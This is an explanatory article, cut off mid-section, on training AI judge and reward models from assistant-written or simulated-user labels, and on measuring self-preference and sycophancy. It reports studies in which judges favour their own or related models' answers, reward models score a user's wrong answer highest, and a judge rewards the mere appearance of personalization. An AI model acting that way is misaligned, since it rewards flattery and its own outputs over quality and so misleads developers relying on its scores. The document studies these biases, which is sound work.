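# Training AI judge models on feedback from assistants or from simulated users: self-preference and sycophancy

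## What a judge model is and who writes its training labels

A judge model is a language model that scores an answer or chooses the better of two. Developers use judge models to compare chatbots and to train new ones, because human raters are slow and expensive. They usually build the judge from an assistant model, which is a language model pretrained on large amounts of text and then trained further to answer users' requests helpfully. Alternatively, they train the judge on an assistant model's verdicts. Known faults of such judges include self-preference, which is favouring their own text more than its quality warrants, and sycophancy, which is favouring answers that agree with or flatter a user who needed correcting. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) proposed building judges from models of users instead, to escape biases specific to assistants. Whether that would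 work depends on where a judge's preferences come from, and therefore on how developers train it.

### What judge models do

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write the task as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ) in their survey of the field, *From Generation to Judgment*. The judge J reads one or more candidate answers C and returns a result R, which can be a score for each candidate, a ranking, or a selection. An ordinary assistant model can do this without extra training if its prompt describes the job. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) reproduce typical prompts in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*. With one, the judge gives an overall score from 1 to 10 covering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. With another, it reads two summaries of an article and picks the better one, though some versions allow a tie.

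Much of this judging serves to rank models. Two common benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions) and Arena-Hard (500), have a judge compare models' answers to each question and report how often each model wins. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites a rank correlation of 96.7% between Arena-Hard's results and those for the harder prompts on LMArena, a site where people vote on models' answers. The two rankings are therefore nearly the same, though a judge could still rank a related model a place or two too high.

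Judges also supply the training signal for other models. A judge used this way is a reward model. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model under training writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists other uses, including filtering data and "best-of-N" sampling, where a model writes N answers to one prompt and the reward model picks the one to keep.

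A judge model's bias can distort a ranking of existing models, and if its scores are used as a training reward, the bias also shapes the next model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β sets how strongly the reward affects the result, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If one answer scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other therefore rises by a factor of e^β, about 2.7 when β is 1, whether the extra point came from accuracy or from flattery.

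### How preference training works

Most reward models learn from pairs of answers. A developer collects prompts, gets two answers to each, and has a labeller pick the better one. The better answer is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, the developer then adds a small layer to an existing language model to turn the model's final internal state into one number, the score r.

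The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons, links the scores to the labels:

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and an answer that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Only the difference between scores affects the probability, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a score of 3.1 has no meaning on its own.

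Training searches for the model weights that make the recorded labels most probable. This comes to the same thing as minimising, on average over all the pairs,

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) = log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen))

If the chosen answer scores two points higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.13 and the weights hardly change. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13, and the update raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected one's.

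This loss has no term for an answer's truth or quality. Suppose many labellers see the same pair and a share q of them choose answer 1. The average loss is then lowest when σ(r₁ − r₂) = q, which means r₁ − r₂ = log(q / (1 − q)). The trained scores therefore estimate how the labellers vote, and a model trained on labellers who vote differently would give the same two answers different scores.

### Who writes the labels

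Training labels traditionally come from human annotators. The survey by Li and colleagues describes these labels as high in quality but limited in scale and coverage. People also disagree. On MT-bench, a benchmark for judges, the highest agreement between humans was 82%.

Real users provide a different kind of label because they judge answers to their own questions. Some vote, as on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena), where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Far more react during ordinary conversations, by thanking the assistant, repeating the request or complaining. These reactions are hard to interpret because, as Naous and colleagues point out, users typically leave without giving explicit feedback. These users have also seen only one answer, so they are rating it rather than comparing it with another.

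Assistant models can write labels cheaply and in bulk. The developer gives the model the prompt, two answers and some criteria, and the model returns a preference, a pair of scores or a written critique. It evaluates the conversation as an outsider rather than as a participant.

User simulators are the newest source. A user simulator is a model that plays the user in a conversation. Developers can make one by prompting an assistant model to play the part. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), the assistant models Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 were given a user profile as instructions and replied to an assistant's answers in character. One profile was named "Less Filler Praise & Sycophancy". Developers can also train a simulator on what real users wrote. UserLM-8b, released by Naous and colleagues, learned to predict the user's side of 343,951 real conversations with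 ChatGPT. Both kinds of simulator can produce simulated-user feedback, which means ratings or reactions from the user's point of view.

Prompting an assistant model to play a user doesn't change the underlying model. In the experiments with user profiles, the same assistant models played the user and judged pairs of answers with the profile in their instructions. Labels from a prompted simulator are therefore still written by an assistant model, and may reflect an assistant's habits as well as the user's supposed point of view.

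*JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) is the historical example of training a judge on assistant-written labels. The researchers took 105,000 questions and instructions from existing collections, gathered answers from 11 open language models, and drew pairs of answers at random. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored both answers in each pair and gave its reasons. The researchers used 100,000 of these judgements, which cost about $4,000, to fine-tune 7, 13 and 33 billion parameter versions of Vicuna, an open assistant model. JudgeLM learned to write two scores as text, optionally followed by reasons, and the answer with the higher score wins. It does not use the Bradley-Terry loss.

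The largest JudgeLM matched GPT-4's verdict on 89% of held-out pairs. This figure shows how well JudgeLM copied GPT-4, and a model that had also copied GPT-4's biases would score just as well. Zhu and colleagues compare their agreement figures with the 82% agreement between humans on MT-bench, which measures something different. The test set from PandaLM, an earlier trained judge, is a better test because people wrote its labels. The largest JudgeLM agreed with those labels 75% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with them 66% of the time.

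### Three ways in which assistant bias can enter

JudgeLM's training answers, labels and starting weights all came from assistant models. Each can bias a judge separately, so replacing one does not remove any bias from the other two.

A judge learns only from the contrasts between answers in its training pairs, so the answers limit what it can learn. If the better answers come mostly from one model, the judge can learn to reward that model's habits of layout and phrasing. Human labels do not prevent this, since the humans would also be choosing between answers that assistants wrote. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of such learning in five reward models. For each of ten language models, it measured how much more probable an answer was under that model than under the others, and then checked whether the reward rose or fell with this measure. The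 correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, though every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with particular language models. The reward models are therefore somewhat sensitive to model-specific style, but the test does not show whether this sensitivity came from the answers, the labels or the starting weights.

The labels decide which answer in a pair counts as better. If GPT-4 preferred a certain style, or agreeable answers, that bias would have affected its 100,000 verdicts wherever it changed which answer won, and training on them would have taught the student the same bias. Simulated-user feedback would change how such a bias reaches the student, at least where the simulator is trained.

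The starting weights matter because a judge begins with whatever its parent model had already learned. To isolate this effect, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from two small assistant models, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Google's Gemma 2 2B, with the same preference data, loss and settings. They then had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based judges ranked words of achievement and independence higher than the Gemma-based judges did, and words of love and friendship lower. The gap stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more, and that many still did not close the gap in a further test with judges based on Alibaba's Qwen models.

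The experiment shows that identical labels can produce judges with different preferences, although it tested only single words and measured values rather than self-preference or sycophancy. Christian and colleagues found the same split in the base versions of Llama and Gemma, which had pretraining but no assistant training, so the bias may not be specific to assistants. A judge built from a base model would still inherit biases from pretraining, though it would avoid any that assistant training adds.

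Developers also have a practical reason to use judges related to the models they train. Malik and colleagues found that RLHF can work markedly worse when the reward model and the model being trained come from different lineages. Fein and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to familiar style may explain part of that advantage. If so, some of the apparent gain from using a related judge is bias.

An experiment on who should write the labels therefore has to use the same answers and starting weights for every judge. UserLM-8b started from the base version of Llama 3 8B, so a judge made from it would differ from JudgeLM in its starting weights even if both were trained on the same labels.

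### One pair of answers, three labellers

The choice of labeller matters most when the user wants one thing and needs another. Suppose a student writes an essay claiming that people use only ten per cent of their brains and that schools should train the rest. The student asks an assistant what is good about the essay. Answer A praises the clear opening, then explains that the ten per cent claim is false and that the argument needs a different basis. Answer B calls the essay original and persuasive and doesn't mention the false claim.

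An assistant model acting as an outside evaluator would probably choose A, because the claim is a well-known myth, the usual criteria include accuracy, and the evaluator has no essay of its own to defend. It could still choose B if the criteria stress following the request, since the student asked for praise, or if the model itself leans towards agreement.

A simulated user with the profile of a proud student would be more likely to choose B, which did what the student asked. The simulator should also respond as if the claim were true, or at least as if it did not know the claim is false. *SimulatorArena* (2025), a benchmark with 909 real conversations between people and language models, treats this difference in information between user and assistant as essential to a meaningful simulation. A prompted simulator may fail to maintain this difference, because the underlying assistant model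 can recognize the myth and may reward the correction. The label also depends on the profile, since a user who dislikes empty praise would choose A. A trained simulator gives no verdict unless someone asks for one or trains it to give one. It writes the student's next message, perhaps a request for help with the conclusion after B or an objection after A, and the developer has to turn that message into a label.

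The real student may well prefer B if asked immediately, but may prefer A a week later, after a teacher has marked the essay down for its central error. Events outside the conversation can change a real user's opinion of an answer, but a simulator that reacts straight after reading the answer has no such later experience to draw on.

These labels then affect how the new assistant behaves. Suppose seven out of ten simulated students choose B. With enough pairs of this kind, the Bradley-Terry loss trains the judge to score B higher than A by log(7/3), or about 0.85. If this judge then supplies the reward with β set to 1, the odds that the new assistant praises rather than corrects are multiplied by 7/3. If an outside evaluator had instead chosen A eight times out of ten, those odds would fall to a quarter of their original value.

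### Self-preference and sycophancy in a judge

A judge model shows self-preference when it favours its own answers more than their quality warrants. The definition includes quality because a strong model's answers may be better than its rivals', in which case the judge is right to rank them first. Li and colleagues, in their work on preference leakage, call self-preference egocentric bias.

A reward model that outputs only a number writes no text that it could favour, so the relevant fault is family preference, a bias towards the outputs of related models, such as the one it started from, the one that labelled its data, or others from the same developer. Li and colleagues distinguish three degrees of relatedness: being the same model, inheritance (where one model is fine-tuned from another or trained on its output), and belonging to the same model family.

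Sycophancy in an assistant means agreeing with or flattering a user when it should correct or resist them. A "sycophantic judge" can mean a judge that prefers flattering answers, as a judge trained on the seven simulated students would. Fein and colleagues tested for this preference by adding a wrong suggestion to the user's question and checking whether reward models then scored the wrong answer highest. They kept only questions that each reward model got right without the suggestion, so ignorance could not explain the errors. The five reward models scored the user's wrong answer highest in 24% to 63% of cases. An older model had the highest rate, but one of the four newer models reached 58%.

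The same phrase can also describe a judge that defers to the opinion of whoever asks for the verdict. If a developer writes "I think the second answer is stronger, do you agree?", the judge may say yes even if it would otherwise have chosen the first. A judge could have one fault without the other, for example by marking down every flattering answer in the student's conversation but still changing its verdict when the developer gives an opinion. Labels from real or simulated users record what the user in the conversation preferred, so they are directly relevant to whether a judge favors flattering answers, and only indirectly relevant, if at all, to whether it defers to the person prompting it.

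## The case for building judges from models of users

Naous and colleagues write that judges made from assistant models are prone to "assistant-specific biases and limited personalization", and that models of users, either prompted or fine-tuned, "could serve as more realistic judges". They make this proposal in two sentences of the discussion in their paper, which came out in October 2025 and appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They do not test the idea. Their experiments measure how well a model plays the user in a conversation, and judging is one of several further uses they suggest.

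The case for such judges is therefore indirect. The experiments give evidence that assistant training leaves habits that a role-playing prompt does not remove, and that training on users' own messages largely avoids these habits. The case also depends on the inference that a model without them would rate answers as users do.

### How UserLM-8b learned to write like a user

The researchers trained UserLM-8b on ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a collection with users in 192 countries. They began with 478,498 English conversations and removed near-duplicates, since one prompt template alone accounted for 81,196 of them. They then split the remaining 384,336 by user, so that no user's messages appeared in both the training and test data.

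They "flipped" each conversation by training the model to predict the user's messages. In a conversation with three user messages, the model first learns to predict the opening message from a short statement of what the user wants. It then learns to predict the second and third messages from that statement and the conversation so far. After the assistant's last reply, it learns to produce a special marker that ends the conversation. This conversation yields four training examples, and the whole training set yielded 1,047,930.

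GPT-4o read each full conversation and wrote the statement of intent. One was that the user wants recommendations of places to see in Algeria. The researchers kept the statements general because a simulator given a fully detailed intent repeated it, while they could not steer one given no intent towards a task. An assistant model therefore helped make the training data, but users wrote the messages that UserLM-8b learned to produce.

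To measure the result, the researchers used perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Here N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) and P is the probability the model gave each actual token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 7 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. On users' messages from PRISM, a separate set of 8,011 conversations, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.42 when given the intent. Llama 3 8B Instruct, an assistant model made from the same base model, had 36.29.

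The researchers also tried starting from the assistant versions of Llama, but the base versions gave lower perplexity at both sizes tested, 1 and 8 billion parameters. Naous and colleagues suggest that this is because assistant training relies on synthetic text unlike what users write, while base models learn from natural text, much of it probably written by people. Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, rated the 8B model's messages 57% likely to be human on average when training started from the assistant version and 80% when it started from the base version. Real users' messages scored 90%.

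Some researchers would use base models without fine-tuning. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) argues that prompted assistants make simulated users more sycophantic and less diverse, and that base models could avoid these problems. The perplexity results are less encouraging. Without fine-tuning, the 8B base model had a perplexity of 40.86 on PRISM, slightly worse than the assistant version, though unfamiliarity with the chat format may explain some of the difference.

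### Whether simulators stay in role

Two tests in the paper are most directly relevant to assistant bias. In the role test, the simulated user has asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. The simulator fails if it picks an answer, because it is then acting as the assistant. In the intent test, the assistant cannot answer an open question and suggests another topic. The simulator passes if it repeats its question instead of taking up the suggestion, as judged by GPT-4o. Each test used 2,000 questions.

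| Simulator | Kept the user role | Kept to its intent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, prompted | 77.55% | 54.95% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, prompted | 63.25% | 78.05% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 80.20% | 88.70% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 38.85% | 70.95% |
| UserLM-8b | 93.95% | 94.65% |
| UserLM-8b recipe, assistant start | 95.45% | 97.75% |
| USP-8b | 98.05% | 97.55% |

GPT-4o answered its own question in about 61% of the role tests, despite being prompted to act as a human user. In both the Llama and GPT pairs, the larger model stayed in the role less often than the smaller one. The claim in the paper's abstract that "better assistants yield worse simulators" is too strong for a comparison of four models. On the intent test, the larger Llama did better than the smaller one.

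USP-8b, an earlier simulator fine-tuned from the same base model on different conversations, scored higher than UserLM-8b on both tests. So did the version of UserLM-8b that started from an assistant. Fine-tuning on users' messages therefore seems to be what keeps a simulator in role, while starting from a base model helps it sound like a user.

Naous and colleagues hypothesize that sycophancy makes prompted assistants drop their intent, because a model trained to please its conversational partner goes along with the partner's suggestion. They did not test this explanation. The result for the assistant start is compatible with it if fine-tuning on users' messages can remove sycophancy. But accepting a change of topic differs from scoring a flattering answer too highly. A simulated user that holds firmly to its aims could also hold firmly to a mistake and mark down an assistant that corrects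 it.

More recent models can still slip out of role when prompted to play a user, though some stay in role much better than others. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) studied how assistants treat users with delusions or in distress, using a model to play the users. The closed models the study tested for this part often responded to a harmful reply by flagging the content instead of continuing as the user. The researchers chose the open model Qwen3.6-27B after a co-author with clinical training judged its messages the most faithful to the personas.

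The paper's best-known result comes from a test with simulated users on 65 maths and programming tasks. GPT-4o, as the assistant, solved 74.6% of them when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues attribute the drop to UserLM-8b simulating users more realistically. Most of the drop came from the maths problems, where the success rate went from 85% to 46%, compared with 70% to 63% in programming. Every piece of information in the maths problems was necessary, but UserLM-8b conveyed only 76.5% of it, compared with 97.1% for GPT-4o. Some of the failures may have happened simply because the simulated user never stated the problem in full. Real users leave things out too, but the experiment didn't include any, so it doesn't show how often they do.

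The researchers also had to constrain and filter UserLM-8b's output to get usable conversations. They stopped it from starting a message with "I", "You" or "Here" and from ending the conversation. They discarded verbatim repetitions and messages of more than 25 words or fewer than three, and attributed the noise to the model's small size. A judge built from the same model might be just as noisy, and its bad verdicts would be harder to spot than repeated messages.

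### The personalization argument

The proposal cites *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) for the claim about limited personalization. This study gave four assistant models a description of a real person and asked which of two responses that person would prefer or had given. The best model, GPT-4, was right 72.5% of the time on average across four datasets, compared with 50% for guessing. One dataset inflates this average, because its descriptions more or less gave the answer away and GPT-4 scored 94.6% on it. GPT-4 averaged about 65% on the other three.

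Dong and colleagues blame what they call persona sparsity, not assistant training. A description often lacks the facts that matter for the question. For example, you can't infer much about what someone likes to drink from knowing that they are a doctor. The researchers gave 300 of the questions to people, who read the same descriptions and voted in groups of three. The people were right 63.3% of the time and GPT-4 62.3%. If people do no better with the same description, a judge built from a user model probably won't either, unless it gets more information about the person.

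GPT-4 could partly tell when it lacked that information. On a set of survey questions, it reported a certainty of at least 80 out of 100 in only 16% of cases, and it was right in 80% of those.

Later work tried giving models better information. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed assistant models examples of a person's past judgements, some with the person's spoken reasons, and asked them to predict that person's next choice between answer A, answer B and neutral. The paper's recommended setup, eight examples with reasons, raised accuracy from 48.2% to 58.1% on judgements of harmlessness and from 50.0% to 55.8% on helpfulness. Examples from the right person also worked better than examples from someone else, so the models did pick up something specific to that person. But the effect was small, and the method did not significantly beat a rule that always guessed the person's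 most frequent answer.

The form in which a judge receives information about a user also affects its accuracy. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 2,830 pairs of answers in which one answer met a particular user's criteria and the other avoided them. Without any information about the user, the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly in at most 75.94% of cases in any subject area. Adding the user's past questions to the prompt lowered accuracy. When a separate model first turned that history into explicit criteria, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the original level.

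Some evidence suggests a fault in the assistant-based judge itself. *APM* (2026) told a model to write as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about them. The personalization score from the judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, rose by 369%. The judge had rewarded the appearance of personalization. The experiment does not show that assistant training was the cause, or that a model of users would avoid the same error.

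Agreement with outside annotators cannot settle whether a judge is personalized. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), graduate students chose the more personalized and useful answer for a given profile, and the judge matched their majority view in 90% of cases. But the students were guessing about somebody else, as were the human readers in the study by Dong and colleagues.

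The proposal identifies a real weakness in personalization but doesn't yet offer a remedy. The released UserLM-8b models users in general because it learned from a broad population, and Naous and colleagues leave simulators of particular groups to future work.

### An earlier attempt to learn from real users

In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already tried to replace assistant-written labels with signals from real users. They worried that training a model on its own feedback creates a loop in which its outputs increasingly reflect its own biases. They too used WildChat, and Jennifer Neville is an author of both papers.

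GPT-4 first searched 148,715 multi-turn conversations for signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and of dissatisfaction, such as a request to revise. An answer that drew a complaint became the rejected answer. GPT-4 then summarized what the user seemed to want and wrote a new answer to fit the summary, and this answer became the chosen one. In a second version of the data, the model under training wrote both answers. The result was 20,281 preference pairs.

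The researchers used these pairs to train assistants directly, without a separate reward model. For comparison, they trained the same assistants on prompts from UltraFeedback, a popular dataset, with GPT-4 choosing the better answer. On conversations held back from training, the Llama 3 assistant trained on answers from GPT-4 beat its UltraFeedback counterpart in 45.5% of comparisons and lost 38.8%. It won 50.8% when the judge, again GPT-4, had a checklist of the user's preferences. Assistants trained on WildFeedback also mostly did better on three standard benchmarks, although the UltraFeedback version of Qwen 2 slightly beat the one trained on GPT-4's answers on two of them. The two datasets also had different prompts, so the gains may not come from the users' feedback.

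Without the checklist, GPT-4 often preferred a model's default answer to one written to suit the user's expressed wishes, but it chose the tailored answer more often when given the checklist. This finding supports the complaint about assistant-based judges more directly, since a general-purpose judge can evidently miss what a particular user asked for. However, telling the judge what the user asked for may be enough to correct this without a new kind of model.

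WildFeedback still relied on an assistant. GPT-4 found the complaints, interpreted them, wrote many of the answers and judged the outcome. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement with human experts was 0.69 for satisfaction but only 0.50 for dissatisfaction, the label used to select the rejected answers. Shi and colleagues add that dissatisfied users are about twice as likely to write feedback, and that some users want things a developer should not reward, such as unfiltered answers. Still, *UXBench* (2026) suggests that reward models trained on authentic user signals "may provide more human-aligned evaluation" than prompted judges.

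### From writing to rating

UserLM-8b was trained to write user messages, so asking it which answer is better takes it outside its training. A developer could instead compare how likely it is to write thanks or a complaint after each answer, or fine-tune it on preference labels. If an assistant model writes those labels, only the new judge's starting weights are free of the assistant's influence. If people write them, the developer again faces the cost that made assistant-written labels attractive.

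Another problem with reading the model's reactions is that most of the text UserLM-8b learned from shows little about how users rate answers. WildFeedback reports that GPT-4 found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in only 12.8% of WildChat's multi-turn conversations. The marker that ends a conversation doesn't show whether the user was satisfied or had given up.

A model can have low perplexity because it predicts a user's spelling, message length and next request well, and still be wrong about whether the user liked the last answer. Other researchers have started to train for more than imitation. *HumanLM* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to match users' underlying states, such as goals and opinions, and argues that this works better than imitating their responses. UserLM-8b's successor, described in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), uses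 supervised fine-tuning only as its starting point. Some newer simulators also produce ratings, but only a comparison with real users' ratings can show whether they are accurate.

Even a judge that perfectly imitated users' ratings would be limited, because people often ask questions whose answers they can't check. A programmer can run the code that an assistant suggests, but someone who asks whether an antihistamine causes weight gain, as a WildChat user did, can tell whether the reply is clear but usually not whether it is true. The user is the best authority on length, tone and whether the reply addressed the request, but a faithful model of that user would be a poor judge of the medical facts.

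Prompted assistants have the opposite problem. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) found that leading models told to play students do not reproduce the students' limitations, a fault it calls "superhuman bias". Their extra knowledge makes them unrealistic students, but it is useful to a judge that has to recognize wrong answers. The two goals conflict in the role test, which a simulator passes by not answering the question, even though a judge of correctness has to know the answer.

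Prompts may distort a small model's judgments more easily than a larger model's. In *SLMJury* (2026), an instruction to be lenient and forgive errors cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B as a judge by 10.2 percentage points, while the accuracy of two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, barely changed. UserLM-8b is built on a close relative of Llama 3.1 8B. The experiment did not involve a simulated user, but it gives a reason to test any judge of that size on questions with known answers before prompting it to act as a satisfied user.

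## How much of a judge's preference for its own text is bias

Self-preference is probably the most thoroughly measured of the assistant biases that Naous and colleagues hoped to escape. Early studies found large effects, but they also counted cases in which the judge's own answer was better or the judge failed to identify the better answer. Excluding these cases usually shrinks the effect. What remains varies widely between models, and some models show no self-preference or underrate their own answers.

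### The first measurements

In the 2023 paper that introduced MT-bench, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues looked for self-preference by comparing the win rates that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 gave to models with those that human judges gave. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave itself one about 25% higher. However, both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to establish a bias. They added that a controlled test would require rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, which is hard to do.

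Panickssery, Bowman and Feng looked for a cause of self-preference in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarize news articles from two datasets. Each model then compared its own summaries with those by people and other models, once to pick the better summary and once to pick the one it had written. Without special training, GPT-4 recognized its own summaries 73.5% of the time. Fine-tuning on 500 examples was enough to raise self-recognition above 90% for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Self-preference rose roughly in line with self-recognition. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary.

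This is stronger evidence than a correlation across existing models, because the researchers changed self-recognition themselves. But the fine-tuning could also have changed something else, such as how much weight the judge gives to familiar phrasing. Since a news summary has no single correct version, the experiment also could not show how much of the models' original preference was deserved.

### Separating quality from bias

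A judge's rate of choosing its own answers includes both deserved wins and bias. Suppose a judge compares its answers with a rival's on 100 questions and chooses its own 70 times. According to a reliable reference, the judge's answers were better on 60 questions and worse on 40. The judge's rate is 20 percentage points above an even split. Quality explains 10 of those points, and the other 10 are excess.

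That excess is a net figure. Suppose the judge chose its own answer on 54 of the 60 questions where that answer was better and on 16 of the 40 where it was worse. It gave itself 16 undeserved wins and missed six deserved ones, so the excess is again 10.

Even the 16 undeserved wins may not be favouritism, because a judge that answered a hard question wrong may also fail to recognize the right answer. Suppose researchers replace the judge's 40 worse answers with equally poor ones from another model, and the judge still chooses them 14 times. Then only two of the 16 wins depend on who wrote the answer. Depending on the method, the same judge has a raw preference of 70%, an excess of 10 points, or a bias of two in 40 on its worse answers.

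### Tasks with checkable answers

The most reliable reference is an answer key. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used 500 maths problems, 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions and a set of programming tasks with automatic tests. Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each judged their own answers against those of the same seven other models. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie.

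Models that did better on a task also chose their own answers more often, with correlations of about 0.8 on all three datasets. Most of this preference was justified. When only one of the two answers was correct and Qwen2.5 72B chose its own, its answer was the correct one about 97% of the time in maths, 84% on factual questions and 85% in programming.

The results look worse for questions that the judge got wrong and its rival got right. Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answer in 86% of these cases in maths and 73% on factual questions. However, the maths figure is an unweighted average over the seven rivals. The judge chose its own wrong answer every time against five of them, but only about half the time against GPT-4o and Mistral Small. A model this good at maths rarely fails a problem that a weak rival solves, so some of the 100% rates probably come from a handful of problems.

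These cases also don't show whether the judge favoured its own text or made an error. A judge that makes an algebra mistake while solving a problem may make it again while marking the solution. Judges that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict chose their own wrong maths answers less often, which suggests that many of the bad verdicts were mistakes about the maths.

### The DBG score

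Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the majority verdict of a panel of three models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, as the "gold" judgement. Its DBG score is the rate at which a judge chooses its own answers minus the rate at which the panel chooses them. The judge in the example above would score 70 − 60 = 10 points.

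They derive the score from the Bradley-Terry model. If δ is the true quality of the judge's answer minus that of its rival's, and b is the extra credit the judge gives its own answer, then

P(judge prefers its own answer) = σ(δ + b)

DBG = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

When b is small, the term in brackets is about b times the slope of the logistic curve at δ. The curve is steepest where the two answers are equally good, so the same bias produces a higher score against a rival of similar quality. With b = 0.5, the DBG score is 12 points if δ is 0 but only 2 points if δ is 3. A low score against a much weaker rival is therefore poor evidence that a judge is unbiased.

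On questions from AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answers over those of Llama 3.1 70B 52.3% of the time. The panel chose Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen slightly underrated itself even though it preferred its own answers more than half the time. Of three related 32B models, Qwen2.5 chose its own answers 2.6 percentage points more often than the panel did, a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 4.8 points more often, and QwQ, another reasoning model, 0.6 points more often. But the panel chose QwQ's answers 92.4% of the time, so QwQ's gap could not have been larger than 7.6 points.

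Scores this small are hard to interpret because the panel is imperfect too. On 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models, human annotators preferred the larger model's answers 63% of the time and the panel 66%, but the annotators and the panel agreed on only 74% of the individual pairs.

Starting from a base model may not avoid the self-preference seen in assistants. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B had a DBG score of 25.6 points, compared with 0.2 for the assistant version. Assistant training is evidently not the only source of self-preference, and may even have reduced it in this case. However, the base model may simply have been a poor judge, which can also raise the score.

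### Comparing the judge's mistakes with another model's

The smallest judge in the DBG study, Qwen2.5 0.5B, had a DBG score of 41.7, while the 14B version scored 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues take this difference as a reason to use larger judges. But a judge that chooses at random picks its own answers half the time. If a good panel would pick them only 8% of the time, random choice alone would produce a DBG score of 42.

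Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* with the replacement step shown in the example. For each question on which the judge's own answer lost, they substitute another model's losing answer and measure how much less likely the judge is to choose it. They reran four earlier studies this way, including those by Panickssery, by Chen and Wei, and by Chen and Wang. The table gives some of their results for AlpacaEval, based on answers released with the DBG study.

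| Judge | Average probability of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1% | 6.8 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | 22.9 points |

The correction reverses the effect of size among these Qwen models. The smallest model chose the worse answer about half the time, regardless of who wrote it, so its high DBG score probably reflects an inability to tell which answer is better. The 32B model chose its own worse answers much less often, but about half of that rate depended on authorship.

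Across all the experiments, half of the self-preference results lost statistical significance, and 44% showed no bias or a negative bias. The paper's introduction attributes 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty. The abstract uses the same percentage for a different quantity, so the results for individual judges are more reliable than this figure.

The correction may overstate the bias of strong judges because it matches answers only by whether they lost. A strong model's losing answer may be closer to correct than the one that replaces it, in which case a judge could have good reason to choose its own more often.

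### Pairs of roughly equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to remove differences in quality before the judging began. They collected answers from 20 models to 100 AlpacaEval questions and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score them from 0 to 10. They treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones, in both orders. The measure of bias is

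β = ρ_own − ρ_other

Here ρ_own is the share of pairs in which the judge chose its own answer both times. The baseline ρ_other is the share of pairs of other models' answers in which the judge chose a designated answer both times. A baseline is necessary because a judge that is easily swayed by the order of the answers will rarely choose the same answer twice.

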